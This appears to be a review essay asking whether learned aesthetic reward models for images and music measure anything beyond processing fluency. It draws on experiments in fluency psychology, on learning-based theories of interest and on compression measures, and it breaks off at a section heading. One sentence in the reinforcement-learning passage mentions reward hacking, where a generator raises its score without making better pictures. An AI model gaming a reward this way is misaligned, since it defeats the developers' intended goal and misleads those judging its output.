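# Do learned reward models of beauty measure anything beyond processing fluency?

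## Learned beauty scores and the fluency theory of beauty

A reward model of beauty is a neural network that predicts how much people will like an image or a piece of music. It outputs a number called the aesthetic score. Developers train the network on human ratings or choices. Where asking people would take too long, they use it to pick training pictures out of billions, choose among several outputs, or steer a generator (the model that makes the images or music).

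In psychology, processing fluency, or fluency for short, is how easily a person takes in and interprets something. According to the fluency theory of beauty, that ease feels good, and people treat the good feeling as their response to the thing itself. On this account, a clear, symmetrical picture of a familiar object pleases viewers partly because it takes little effort to process.

If the fluency theory is right, a reward model might measure only how easy a picture is to process. To judge whether it measures anything more, we need to know how the scores are produced and what psychologists have found.

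### How a reward model learns to score

Nearly all of these models have two parts. The larger part is an encoder, a network already trained for another purpose, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. In 2022 and 2023 the encoder was usually CLIP, an OpenAI model that places pictures and captions in the same space, so that a picture lies close to text that describes it. A much smaller part turns the embedding into a score. Training on human judgements adjusts this smaller part and often the encoder too.

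The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a simple linear model. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, trained it on images that people had rated from 1 to 10 for how much they liked them. It multiplies each number in an image's CLIP embedding by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the score is how far the image lies along one direction in CLIP's space. Schuhmann also tried deeper networks, and some had slightly lower error on the ratings. He kept the linear version because its ranking of web images looked best to him, so the final model reflects his taste as well as the raters'.

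Ratings have a well-known weakness, which is that one person's 7 may be another's 5. Most later image models therefore learn from preference pairs: two outputs, usually for the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. Turning choices into scores requires a rule that connects them, and the common one is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

Here s_A and s_B are the two scores. Suppose image A scores 1.5 and image B scores 0.5. Then s_B − s_A is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the predicted probability that a person picks A is 1/1.37, or about 0.73.

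Training compares that expectation with the person's choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice, so it is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training then raises the chosen option's score and lowers the other's, both in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the option not chosen. A choice of B therefore changes the scores nearly three times as much as a choice of A (0.73 against 0.27).

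The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no predictions, so a score of 1.5 is meaningful only in comparison with another score. The formula also doesn't distinguish between kinds of disagreement. A 0.73 probability of choosing A over B could come from 100 people who each choose A 73% of the time, or from 73 who firmly prefer A and 27 who firmly prefer B.

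Developers have built these models in different ways. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) trained PickScore, which encodes the prompt and the image separately and scores how well the two embeddings align. Users could declare a tie, and the model was trained to predict 50/50 for ties. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) replaced CLIP with a newer vision-language model and had the network predict a mean and a spread for each score. A wide spread moves the predicted probability closer to one half, which softens the effect of unreliable labels.

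Because PickScore takes the prompt as an input, an image can score highly because it is beautiful or because it shows what the user asked for. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often selected more attractive images than plain CLIP did, though these sometimes matched the prompt less closely.

### What developers do with the scores

In an early use of the predictor, Schuhmann filtered 2.37 billion images with English captions from LAION-5B, an open collection of links to web images. A threshold of 5 kept 600 million of them, about a quarter, and a threshold of 6.5 kept 625,000, about one in 3,800. The team behind the image generator Stable Diffusion trained its first version on the images that scored above 5.

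Some developers now use such filters sparingly. Lee, Millon and colleagues argue in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that aesthetic filters bring in hidden biases, since a filter may mark a deliberately blurred image as low quality. For their generator, Krea 2, they use the scores only to throw out extremely poor images.

The second use is ranking images, where a developer generates many images for one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. When Kirstain and colleagues tried this, human raters preferred PickScore's selection to the generator's ordinary output in 71.4% of comparisons, and to an earlier aesthetics predictor's selection in 85.1%. The same scores can rank whole generators. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues ranked six generators by their model's average score and got the same order as human judges, while plain CLIP scores agreed only loosely with the human order (a rank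 correlation of 0.60). However, the test covered only six generators, and the judges were the researchers themselves.

The third use is training a generator by reinforcement learning. The generator produces a group of images for a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and training makes images like the high-scoring ones more likely. Lee and colleagues describe a general aesthetic reward, trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, as the main driver of this stage in Krea 2. It is combined with separate rewards for following the prompt, rendering text and avoiding structural errors, partly because a generator can learn to raise a score without making better pictures, which is known as reward hacking. The content of the score has its greatest influence in this use because it changes which pictures the generator makes, instead of only filtering existing ones.

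Seven public models recur in research on these questions. Besides those above, they include HPSv2 and two models that score sound. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) made HPSv2 by training CLIP on the choices of hired annotators. In *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics*, Tjandra, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a sound model on ratings rather than pairwise comparisons, with separate ratings for production quality, production complexity, enjoyment and usefulness. In *SongEval*, Yao, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of full-length songs, most of them AI-generated, for coherence, memorability, natural vocal phrasing, clarity of structure and overall musicality, and trained predictors on them.

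| Model | Date | Human labels behind it | Output | Latest documented use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor V2 | August 2022 | 1–10 ratings of AI images, logos and about 250,000 photographs | One score per image | 2026: filtering and evaluation |
| ImageReward | 2023 | 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators | One score per image and prompt | 2025: listed among current preference metrics |
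| PickScore | May 2023 | 584,000 choices by users of a web application | One score per image and prompt | October 2026: its training data |
| HPSv2 | June 2023 | 798,000 choices by hired annotators | One score per image and prompt | 2025: its data, extended for HPSv3 |
| Meta Audiobox Aesthetics | January 2025 | 1–10 ratings of 97,000 clips of speech, sound and music | Four scores per clip | May 2026: a citation |
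| SongEval | May 2025 | 1–5 ratings of 2,399 songs by 16 musically trained raters | Five scores per song | 2026: a public competition |
| HPSv3 | August 2025 | 1.17 million comparisons by annotators and Midjourney users | A mean and a spread per image and prompt | 2025: choosing among generated images |

The LAION predictor, the oldest of the seven, has the clearest record of current use. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) describes it as widely used both to select training data and to evaluate generated images. SongEval is also in current use. *The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (2026) used its ratings as training data and its predictor as the official baseline.

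The evidence that PickScore is still in use concerns its training data, Pick-a-Pic, more than the model. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward to each of 631 Pick-a-Pic users from their recorded choices. *JASTIN* (2026), a paper on automatic audio evaluation, cites Audiobox Aesthetics, which is weaker evidence of use. The latest evidence for ImageReward, HPSv2 and HPSv3 is from 2025, but free models tend to stay in evaluation scripts for years, so any of them may still be in use.

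### Beauty as ease of processing

The fluency theory of beauty comes from the psychologists Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004), in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*. Their central claim is that the more fluently a person can process an object, the more positive the person's aesthetic response. Beauty therefore arises from the interaction between the object and the person, whereas older writers had located it either in the object's proportion or symmetry or in the beholder's private taste.

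They define beauty as pleasure that a person takes in an object directly, without reasoning about it. They distinguish it from artistic value because a work may have either without the other. A modern work, for example, may have artistic value but give no such pleasure. This definition suits a comparison with reward models because most of the raters who supplied those models' training data said which picture they liked and did not assess its merit as art.

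Ease of processing has several sources. Perceptual fluency comes from form, such as contrast, clarity, symmetry and simplicity. Ease also comes from meaning, as when reading a word helps someone grasp a matching picture faster. Typicality, or closeness to the average of a category, is another source. Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman (2024), in *Fluency, prediction and motivation*, cite many studies in which people prefer typical faces, birds and watches, partly because typical examples are easier to process.

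Reber and colleagues give two reasons why easy processing would feel good. Quick, error-free processing is a sign that recognition is going well and that the mind has the right knowledge available. It is also a sign of familiarity, and familiar things are less likely to do harm. Some physiological evidence supports the link between ease and pleasure. In experiments by Winkielman and Cacioppo, easier pictures produced more activity over the muscle that draws the mouth into a smile, within three seconds and before the participants had given any rating. Activity over the frowning muscle did not change with fluency.

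Testing the theory takes care because a sharp picture and a blurred one differ in more than how easily people process them, and people might simply like sharpness. Experimenters therefore try to change how easy a picture is to process while changing the picture as little as possible. They raise or lower its contrast with the background, show it for a longer or shorter time, or prime it by first showing something that helps or hinders recognition. Priming is the cleanest of these methods because the picture itself stays the same.

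In *Effects of perceptual fluency on affective judgments* (1998), Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz varied perceptual fluency in three ways, testing 109 people in total. In the priming experiment, they flashed a faint contour, too briefly for anyone to notice, before a slightly degraded picture of an everyday object. When the contour matched the picture, people recognised the object faster and liked the picture more. In the other experiments, higher contrast made shapes seem prettier and less ugly, and longer exposure raised liking and lowered dislike.

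Those paired questions help test a rival explanation. Some psychologists have argued that fluency produces neutral mental activity, which people interpret as whatever quality they are asked about. If so, pictures that are easier to process should also seem uglier when people are asked about ugliness, but they seemed less ugly. This result does not rule out another explanation, that fluency amplifies whatever feeling a picture already evokes, making pleasant pictures more pleasant and unpleasant ones worse. Only pictures with unpleasant content can test that explanation. The answer affects what to look for in a reward model, because under amplification, greater ease should lower the score of a repellent image.

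A further experiment tested whether liking depends on ease of processing itself or on the feeling it produces. Winkielman and Fazendeiro showed people a word before each picture and found that they liked the picture more when the word was related to it. They then played background music, telling one group that it might affect how easily things came to mind and another that it might affect their feelings. The first group still preferred pictures with related words, but the second no longer did, because they attributed the pleasant feeling to the music instead of the picture. Reber and colleagues conclude that liking rests on the feeling that ease produces, not on ease alone.

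The effects can be small. In *Do I really feel it?*, Forster, Fabi and Leder (2015) showed 55 people 120 line drawings of common objects under a layer of visual noise. Each drawing appeared for 100, 200, 300 or 400 milliseconds before a burst of random noise replaced it. The participants wore electrodes that recorded nothing. After most drawings they saw a fake skin-response curve, which they believed showed whether their processing had been easy or hard. They then rated on seven-point scales how much they liked the drawing and how easy it had been to process.

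Both manipulations affected liking, and neither changed the effect of the other. Average liking rose from about 3.74 at 100 milliseconds to 3.95 at 400. It was 3.72 after false feedback of hard processing and 3.92 after false feedback of easy processing. Real and believed ease therefore each moved liking by about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. Within a typical participant, ratings of liking and felt ease correlated at 0.42, so felt ease left more than four fifths of the variation in liking unexplained, even for drawings as plain as these. The correlation may overstate the relationship, since each person gave both ratings within seconds of each other.

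A few hundred milliseconds is a narrow range of ease, so that fifth of a point does not measure the share of fluency in everyday taste. A crisp portrait and a murky abstract probably differ far more in ease, but they also differ in many other ways, so the laboratory result does not carry over directly to the pictures that reward models score.

### Where the two meet

Suppose a person's liking for a picture is the sum of the effect of fluency, the effect of everything else, and some noise. A reward model is trained only to predict liking, without measurements of either effect, so it can use any visible feature that correlates with liking. If contrast, symmetry and typicality make pictures easier to process, and people choose easier-to-process pictures more often, the model will learn to reward those features even if no one intended it to.

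A reward model can pick up only some fluency this way, because ease also depends on the viewer and the task. Yoo and colleagues describe experiments in which people liked androgynous faces when they only had to detect that a face was present, which was easy, but disliked the same faces when they had to sort them into male and female, which was hard. A reward model receives the image and perhaps a prompt, but no information about who is looking or why, so it can learn at most the ease that its raters had in common. Later theories add a further complication, that difficulty can also appeal to people through interest and learning.

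A model's accuracy does not show how much of its score reflects fluency. PickScore agreed with users' choices 70.5% of the time, compared with 56.8% for random guessing, but that margin could come from ease of processing, content, a better match with the prompt, or some mix of these. The blurred photograph that worried Lee and colleagues is ambiguous in the same way, because a model that measured only ease would mark it down, and so would a model that had learned photography well but was trained on too few deliberately blurred pictures. If liking depends on fluency at all, a model that predicts liking well will have learned some of it, and the open question is what else it has learned.

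## Deciding what would count as more than fluency

Whether a reward model has learned anything besides fluency depends on how broadly fluency is defined. Suppose a model gives a high score to a sharp photograph of an ordinary golden retriever. If fluency means only the ease of processing that comes from form, the sharpness counts as fluency, but a preference for dogs does not. If fluency includes typicality, the dog's resemblance to the average golden retriever counts too. If it also includes how easily people find a meaning in the picture, hardly any reason for liking the photograph falls outside it.

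### Narrow and wide definitions

Some researchers define fluency much more broadly than others. *Processing Bias* (2019), on attraction in humans and other animals, includes both how effectively and how efficiently a brain processes something. Yoo and colleagues separate perceptual fluency from conceptual fluency, the ease of working out what something means. They also separate absolute ease from ease relative to what a person expected. For example, a Jackson Pollock painting may look impenetrable but turn out to be surprisingly easy to process.

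The widest definition of fluency is statistical. *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder* (2026) equates fluency with the evidence lower bound, the quantity that one common kind of generative network maximises in training. The bound is high for a given face when the network can rebuild the face accurately from a short internal description that is itself probable. Fluent faces are therefore roughly the probable ones, and the paper's results on faces with attractiveness ratings support this idea. But the probability a network assigns depends on everything it has learned, including which subjects are common, so this definition would count even a preference for common subjects as fluency.

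To test the claim that a score is "only fluency", experimenters need a measure of ease that doesn't involve asking people what they like. They can use ease at first sight, which is how quickly and accurately people recognise a picture, or how easy they say it feels, before they have put any work into it. Perceptual fluency and typicality both contribute to this ease, so each needs its own measurement. If a picture gets easier after a minute's thought, experimenters should record that change separately, because otherwise a picture could count as fluent whether it was easy or hard at first.

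### Liking for difficult things

The change in ease should be measured separately from ease at first sight, because people often like things that are hard to process at first. The psychologist Berlyne proposed that liking follows an inverted U, rising with novelty, complexity and uncertainty up to a moderate level and then falling because the viewer becomes too aroused. If ease at first sight were all that mattered, liking should only fall as complexity rises.

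The evidence on complexity is mixed. *Stimulus Complexity Can Enhance Art Appreciation* (Husselman, Filho and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which liking falls with complexity, others in which it rises, and others that found the inverted U. It also describes an explanation of the U based on fluency alone. When a picture is very simple, viewers can tell why it feels easy and discount the feeling, as people did in the background-music experiment. When it is somewhat more complex, the source of the ease is less obvious, so the feeling makes them like the picture more, but a much more complex picture produces little ease to increase their liking.

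Berlyne's proposal is also hard to refute. Belke, Leder and Carbon (2015) object in *When Challenging Art Gets Liked* that the best level of stimulation depends heavily on the situation, and that people looking at art may enjoy far more stimulation than they would elsewhere. Unless researchers say in advance where the peak lies, they can read a rising line as the left half of the inverted U and a falling line as the right half. So if a reward model's score peaked at moderate complexity, that alone would not show that it measured more than fluency.

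### Pleasure and interest

A different answer is that "liking" mixes two responses, pleasure and interest. Graf and Landwehr (2017) tested their model of these responses in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*. In the model, pleasure comes from ease during quick, automatic processing. Interest comes later, if the viewer is motivated to keep processing the picture, and it grows as the initial difficulty of processing decreases.

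The researchers started with 458 abstract digital pictures by one artist. In a preliminary study, 904 people rated how easy the pictures were to think about, and the researchers chose three hard, three medium and three easy ones, with average ratings of about 37, 56 and 75 on a 101-point scale. In the main experiment, 424 people first rated the ease of all nine pictures. Some then gave gut reactions, while others had to think hard about a title for each picture and write it down before reacting. Each person rated either how pleasing or how interesting the pictures were. Everyone then rated ease again, and the change in their ratings measured how much difficulty had gone away.

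The easier the pictures were to process, the more pleasing they were, and how easy they felt explained part of this increase. Interest did not differ reliably between the three levels of difficulty (p = 0.073). Thinking up titles made the pictures more interesting and easier to process, and the hard pictures gained the most ease. Graf and Landwehr conclude that easy pictures gained interest from being pleasant and hard pictures gained it from becoming easier, so the two effects cancelled out.

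A picture's fluency affected pleasure through felt ease much more strongly than it affected interest through reduced difficulty. The standardised effect was between 0.19 and 0.30 for pleasure and between −0.034 and −0.003 for interest, so the effect on interest was less than a tenth as large on a middle estimate. The order of the ratings is also a problem, because people rated interest before they gave the second ease rating. Their interest in a picture may have made it seem easier, rather than the other way round.

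In a second experiment, Graf and Landwehr tested whether pleasure or interest matters more for an overall judgement. They showed 502 people mock advertisements for chairs, lamps or bicycles, some typical in design and some unusual. Half of the backgrounds fitted the product, such as a wardrobe beside a chair. The others, such as a park, were meant to puzzle people into thinking harder. People found typical chairs and lamps more pleasing and attractive. They found unusual ones more interesting, mainly against the puzzling backgrounds. When the researchers put both responses into one statistical model, typicality affected attractiveness reliably only through pleasure.

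Contrary to the prediction, people rated the unusual bicycles as more pleasing, interesting and attractive than the typical ones. Graf and Landwehr excluded the bicycles from the analysis, suggesting that the typical ones may have looked impractical. That may be right, but excluding one of three products after seeing its results makes the findings for the other two less convincing.

If the result holds, a reward model trained on quick overall choices would learn mostly about pleasure. Its labels would contain little information about interest, even if interest is a real part of how people respond to pictures.

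### What effort adds

Belke and colleagues compared five accessible portraits, by painters including Leonardo and Manet, with five challenging ones, by painters including Picasso and Klee. Forty-eight people rated how much they liked each portrait from 1 to 7. Half then judged every portrait on 20 further scales, while the other half looked at the portraits equally often and for about as long without judging anything. Both groups then rated their liking again. Later experiments included half-second viewings, a new set of portraits, and a final rating of different portraits by the same artists.

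The table shows average liking before and after the middle phase for the participants who knew less about art, with 11 or 12 people in each row.

| What people did in between | Challenging portraits | Accessible portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Judged them on 20 scales | 2.72 → 3.78 | 4.30 → 4.42 |
| Looked for about the same time | 3.00 → 2.90 | 4.02 → 4.22 |
| Saw repeated half-second glimpses | 3.06 → 3.27 | 4.04 → 4.30 |
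| Judged a new set on 20 scales | 2.48 → 3.25 | 4.43 → 4.13 |
| Judged portraits, then rated others by the same artists | 3.05 → 3.28 | 4.62 → 3.60 |

Judging the challenging portraits raised liking for them by about a point in the first experiment and three quarters of a point in the replication, but merely looking at them did not raise it. Little of the gain carried over to other portraits in the same style, which suggests that people had found something in the particular picture and had not just got used to the artist. Viewing time alone also seems to add little, since *Beauty at a glance* reports that people took no more pleasure in images after 30 seconds than after one second.

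These groups were small, though, and participants who knew more about art showed no consistent gain. The accessible portraits were still liked more after the judging. Participants rated liking, atypicality, complexity and realism before and after, but not ease of processing, so the ratings cannot show whether the challenging portraits were liked more because they had become easier to process.

An earlier experiment that Husselman and colleagues describe comes closer to answering that. It used simple and complex abstract artworks, grouped into five levels by how easily people could find meaning in them. People rated the complex works as more beautiful than the simple ones at the three levels where meaning came most easily, but complexity made no significant difference at the other two. Complexity therefore seems to make a work more beautiful when people can find meaning in it easily enough.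 In their own study of street art, Husselman and colleagues found that people liked the more interesting images more. However, they had sorted the images by interest beforehand, and people may call pictures interesting because they like them.

### A model that adds learning to ease

Brielmann and Dayan (2022), in *A Computational Model of Aesthetic Value*, put ease and learning into a single equation. They assume that a viewer has an internal model of what the world looks like, and that perception works better the more accurate the model is. The value of a picture is then a weighted sum:

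value = w₁ × present ease + w₂ × gain in expected future ease

In a 2021 talk on the model, Brielmann and Dayan defined present ease as the logarithm of the probability that the viewer's model gives to the picture. Seeing the picture also shifts the centre of the viewer's model towards it. The second term measures whether this shift makes the viewer's model a better match for the pictures the viewer expects to see in the long run.

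In an example of how a harder picture can score higher than an easier one, pictures differ only in how abstract they are. A viewer used to realistic pictures has an internal model centred on 0, but has just taken a job in a museum of modern art and expects future pictures to average 4. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. Ignoring constants, present ease is minus half the squared distance between the picture and the model's centre, and expected future ease is minus half the squared distance between that centre and 4. Each picture moves the centre a fifth of the way towards itself, and both weights are 1.

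A picture at 0 is as easy as possible but produces no learning, so its value is 0. A picture at 1 has a present ease of −0.5, but it moves the centre from 0 to 0.2, which raises expected future ease from −8 to −7.22, a gain of 0.78. Its value is therefore −0.5 + 0.78 = 0.28, which is higher than the easier picture's.

| Picture | Present ease | Gain in future ease | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
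| Somewhat abstract (1) | −0.5 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Very abstract (2) | −2 | 1.52 | −0.48 |
| Unusually realistic (−1) | −0.5 | −0.82 | −1.32 |

The first three rows trace an inverted U, although the equation has no term for arousal or an ideal level of complexity. The last row shows that difficulty has no value of its own. The unusually realistic picture is exactly as hard to process as the somewhat abstract one, but it moves the viewer's model away from the pictures to come. A viewer who expected to keep seeing only familiar pictures would value the familiar picture most.

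According to Brielmann and Dayan's 2021 preprint, simulations with a simple version of the model reproduce known effects of exposure, complexity and symmetry on ratings. This result is encouraging, but the test is modest because researchers already knew the effects and could adjust the weights to fit them. The model also explains little about content. *Aesthetic experience models human learning* points out that Brielmann and Dayan did not design the model to cover pleasure from theme, character or plot.

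The second term depends on what a particular viewer has seen and expects to see. An ordinary reward model has no information about the viewer, so it cannot calculate this term. At most, it could learn that its raters tended to find certain kinds of picture worth the effort.

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) had proposed a similar theory in terms of file size. A picture is beautiful to an observer if they can encode it in few bits, given what they already know, and interesting if they are getting better at encoding it. If a picture takes 1,000 bits at first and 700 once the observer has noticed a repeating pattern, the compression progress is 300 bits. Random noise offers no progress because studying it never shortens the encoding, and a blank page offers none because its encoding is already short. Schmidhuber keeps beauty and interest separate, whereas Brielmann and Dayan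 add them into one value. Schmidhuber also defines progress as better compression of what the observer has already seen, while Brielmann and Dayan define it as being better prepared for what the viewer will see next.

### Whether interest is just more fluency

Defenders of the fluency theory can reply that all of this is still fluency. If interest comes from difficulty going away, it comes from a change in fluency, and people are still enjoying ease, only later. Yoo and colleagues discuss several proposals of this kind, in which people feel good because their processing improves faster than they expected.

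This reply can be tested, because it implies that people should not enjoy a difficult picture that never gets easier. The experiment with complex abstract art supports this, since complexity raised beauty ratings only where people could find a meaning fairly easily. But Yoo and colleagues cite research in which some viewers responded positively to ambiguous works even though they never settled on an interpretation.

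To deal with such cases, Yoo and colleagues add the viewer's goals to the theory. Someone who wants certainty will value ease, and someone who wants to be puzzled will value difficulty. The theory would be unfalsifiable if researchers inferred a viewer's goal from what they liked, because liking an easy picture would then show a wish for certainty and liking a hard one would show a wish to be puzzled.

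The extended theory is testable if experimenters set or measure viewers' goals first. In one experiment that Yoo and colleagues cite, people put in an exploratory frame of mind preferred unusual patterns, but people in a control condition did not. Yoo and colleagues also make a prediction that they describe as untested: people will like ambiguous art when they only have to think about it, and dislike it when they have to reach a clear conclusion.

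In exchange, the extended theory loses predictive power. Yoo and colleagues accept that people admire Picasso's *Guernica* largely for its anti-war message, and that the difficulty of making out its parts matters little. They also cite evidence that patterns from a negative category get worse ratings when they are easier to recognise, as the amplification account predicts. Whether ease also adds some pleasure of its own in such cases is still disputed. Either way, if goals and content can override or reverse the effect of ease, then ease is only one of several causes of liking. Preference pairs do not usually record what the rater wanted from the picture, so the extended theory, unlike a claim about ease at first sight, makes few definite predictions about a reward model's score.

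### What predicts human ratings beyond form

A reward model can learn more than form only if human ratings reflect more than form. In *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value* (2023), Iigaya, Yi and colleagues scanned the brains of six people while each rated 1,000 paintings from 0 to 3. The researchers described every painting by low-level features that software can compute, such as average hue and brightness, and by four high-level features: whether the painting was abstract or concrete, dynamic or still, hot or cold, and positive or negative in mood. Thirteen people with experience of art judged the high-level features.

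A weighted sum of these features, with different weights for each person, predicted that person's ratings of paintings not used to fit the weights. A neural network adapted from object recognition predicted the ratings about as well without any list of features. In the brain, early visual areas mostly tracked low-level features, and high-level features became more prominent in later areas.

This doesn't prove that content matters in addition to form, because the same team had found earlier that combinations of low-level features could reproduce a significant part of what the high-level ones explained. A painting's mood, for example, may depend partly on its colours. Some high-level features may also affect how easily a painting is processed, since a concrete scene is usually easier to recognise than an abstract one.

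Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, compared vision with language. They used 900 photographs, each rated for beauty by at least 100 people. For each of many networks, none of them trained to judge beauty, they fitted a linear formula that predicted a photograph's average rating from the network's internal numbers. They then measured how much of the variation in ratings the formula captured, after allowing for noise in the ratings.

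| What the prediction used | Share of explainable variation |
|---|---|
| Best network trained on images without any words | 75% |
| OpenAI's CLIP networks, trained on images with captions | 81–87% |
| Counts of the words in a machine-written caption | 19% |
| A language model's reading of that caption | 39% |
| Best combination of caption writer and language model | 60% |

CLIP had also trained on different data from the other networks, so Conwell and colleagues compared networks with the same design and training images. Adding captions to the training raised the share by about 7 percentage points. Language therefore helped a little, but networks trained without it accounted for most of the share.

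Beauty ratings could still depend largely on content. A network trained only on images can learn to tell beaches from car parks because they look different, so comparing vision with language does not separate fluency from content. The captions are better evidence for content. A short description such as "a sunset over the sea" leaves out contrast and sharpness, yet captions alone predicted up to 60% of the explainable variation. However, sunsets tend to have strong colours and simple layouts, so some of that 60% may reflect form that the words imply. The photographs also came from a set assembled to cover a wide range of emotions, which probably made subject matter more important than it would be in a set of pleasant pictures.

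In the experiment, a linear formula applied to CLIP, like the LAION predictor's, was enough to recover most of what people agreed on about the beauty of these photographs. So if a reward model built on CLIP measures only perceptual fluency, the likely reason is its labels or training, because CLIP encodes much more than that. Still, a model can predict ratings well without arriving at them the way people do. *Special and General Computational Aesthetics* (2026) draws this distinction between measuring aesthetic judgements and modelling how they form.

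### Three claims to test separately

"The score measures more than fluency" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another. It is better to test three claims:

1. The score is only perceptual fluency.
2. The score adds content or typicality.
3. The score also tracks interest, meaning or artistic merit.

If the score measures only perceptual fluency, two pictures whose form makes them equally easy to process should get the same score, whatever they show. Consistent differences between such pairs would refute the claim, as long as the pairs are well matched. If the measure of ease missed some aspect of form, such as colour harmony, the score could seem to measure more than fluency when it doesn't.

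If a model gives average-looking faces higher scores, the scores depend on more than form, but the fluency theory can still explain them. Ease at first sight does not explain a higher score for a mother and child than for a car crash when both pictures are equally typical of their kind and equally easy to recognise. An experimenter therefore has to vary how typical a picture is separately from what it shows.

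Showing that a reward model measures interest, meaning or artistic merit requires evidence from outside its preference labels. Evidence of interest could be separate ratings of interest, or a record of how liking changes as people work to understand a picture. For meaning, it could be people's accounts of what they took a picture to be about, and for merit, the judgements of people who know the art form. The model's score would have to predict these after allowing for form, typicality and subject, and it might predict one but not the others.

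Merit in particular can conflict with liking. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), readers compared stories written by language models and by people. Those who understood kitsch as the researchers did rated the machine-written stories as kitschier, yet almost everyone enjoyed them more. In one group, readers had an 80% chance of preferring the machine-written story when they found it kitschier, 28 percentage points higher than when they found the human story kitschier. A reward model trained on those readers' choices could predict enjoyment very well and still rank the stories incorrectly by merit.

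## Measuring how easily a picture is processed

The most direct ways to measure ease are to time how fast people recognise a picture and to ask them how easy it feels. Dibot, Tieo and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity in an artificial neural network predicts beauty*, point out that reaction times also depend on how quickly people can move, and that people are unreliable at reporting ease. Both methods are also slow when a test needs thousands of pictures, so researchers have looked for measures that a computer can calculate from the picture alone.

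### File compression

One such measure is how much a picture's file shrinks when compressed. The PNG format predicts each pixel from its neighbours, stores only the errors, and shortens repeated sequences. The compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the uncompressed size, and a low ratio means the picture is simple. The measure takes little computation, is easy to repeat, and needs no raters or trained network.

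*Beauty and structural complexity* (Lakhal, Darmon and colleagues, 2019) compared pictures' compression ratios with people's preferences. The team generated two sets of six abstract pictures, ranging from smooth shapes to fine noise. In the first set, the ratio rose from 0.045 for the smoothest picture to 0.41 for pure noise. About 350 volunteers and 700 paid participants then chose between pairs of pictures.

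The volunteers liked the fourth and fifth pictures in each set most. Those pictures had ratios of 0.22 and 0.40 in the first set but only 0.044 and 0.095 in the second, so the ratio people liked best depended on the kind of picture. The first set's fifth picture (0.40) and pure noise (0.41) had nearly the same ratio, but the volunteers preferred the fifth picture.

Lakhal and colleagues added a step called coarse-graining before compression to separate structure from noise. They turned each picture black and white, then recoloured each patch based on its share of black pixels. For the first set, a patch became white if at most 23% of it was black, black if more than 77% was, and grey otherwise. Noise turns almost entirely grey and then compresses well, while large shapes survive. The new ratio peaked at about the same pictures as preference did.

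The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers chose the patch size and threshold separately for each set to get the best fit, then rescaled and shifted the curve. With only six pictures in a set, those adjustments made a good fit likely even if the measure was poor. Coarse-graining also gives low ratios to both smooth shapes and pure noise, so a low ratio no longer means that a picture is easy to take in. The researchers describe the new ratio as a measure of interestingness, and it needs further testing before anyone uses it as a measure of ease.

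### Simple pictures and easily seen pictures

Even the raw ratio measures how simple a picture is, not how easily it is processed. Four black-and-white pictures, each 8 pixels by 8, show the difference: a blank field, a checkerboard with one-pixel squares, random noise, and this face-like pattern.

```
. . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . .
. # # . . # # .
. # # . . # # .
. . . . . . . .
. # . . . . # .
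. . # # # # . .
. . . . . . . .
```

The first measure is the length of a simple code. The code stores each distinct row once, in 8 bits, and then uses 3 bits for each of the 8 positions to record which row belongs there. Its length is therefore 24 bits plus 8 bits for each distinct row. The face has four distinct rows, so its code is 24 + 32 = 56 bits long.

The second measure is a crude model of early vision, where many cells respond to edges. It has 112 units, one for each pair of horizontally or vertically neighbouring pixels. A unit is active if its two pixels differ.

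| Picture | Code length | Active units |
|---|---|---|
| Blank field | 32 bits | 0 |
| Checkerboard | 40 bits | 112 |
| Face-like pattern | 56 bits | 34 |
| Noise | usually 88 bits | about 56 |

Ranked by code length, the pictures from easiest to hardest are blank field, checkerboard, face, noise. Ranked by active units, they are blank field, face, noise, checkerboard. The checkerboard goes from second easiest to hardest because its pattern takes few bits to describe but has an edge between every two adjacent pixels. People's reactions give the second ranking some support. *Less is more* (Tang, Cunningham and Walther, 2025) cites research in which stripes and dot patterns provoke very high neural activity and are uncomfortable to look at.

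Neither measure captures why people find the face easy to process. People find upside-down faces harder to read, but turning the face upside down changes neither its code length (56 bits) nor its number of active units (34). Both measures also rank the blank field as easiest, although it contains nothing to recognise.

A blurred photograph is another picture that is simple but hard to see. Suppose six neighbouring pixels in a patch of foliage have brightnesses of 12, 90, 30, 81, 21 and 75. Blurring replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours, so the middle four become 44, 67, 44 and 59. The steps between those four pixels shrink from 60, 51 and 60 to 23, 23 and 15. PNG then has smaller errors to store, so the file shrinks. But the visual system uses the same steps to find the outlines of objects, so blurring also makes the outlines harder to see. Lowering a photograph's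 contrast has a similar effect.

A reward model that gives such a photograph a lower score may therefore be rewarding ease of seeing. Experimenters who measured fluency only by compression could wrongly conclude that the model measures something beyond fluency.

Some researchers distinguish ease of processing from simplicity in their hypotheses. *Beauty and the beholder* proposes that people prefer the patterns to which the visual system is most sensitive, which need not be the simplest ones. *Contributions of statistical regularity and image complexity to rapid aesthetic evaluation* treats complexity and real-world regularities, such as showing an object from its usual viewpoint, as separate influences on ease of processing.

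### Four measures of form

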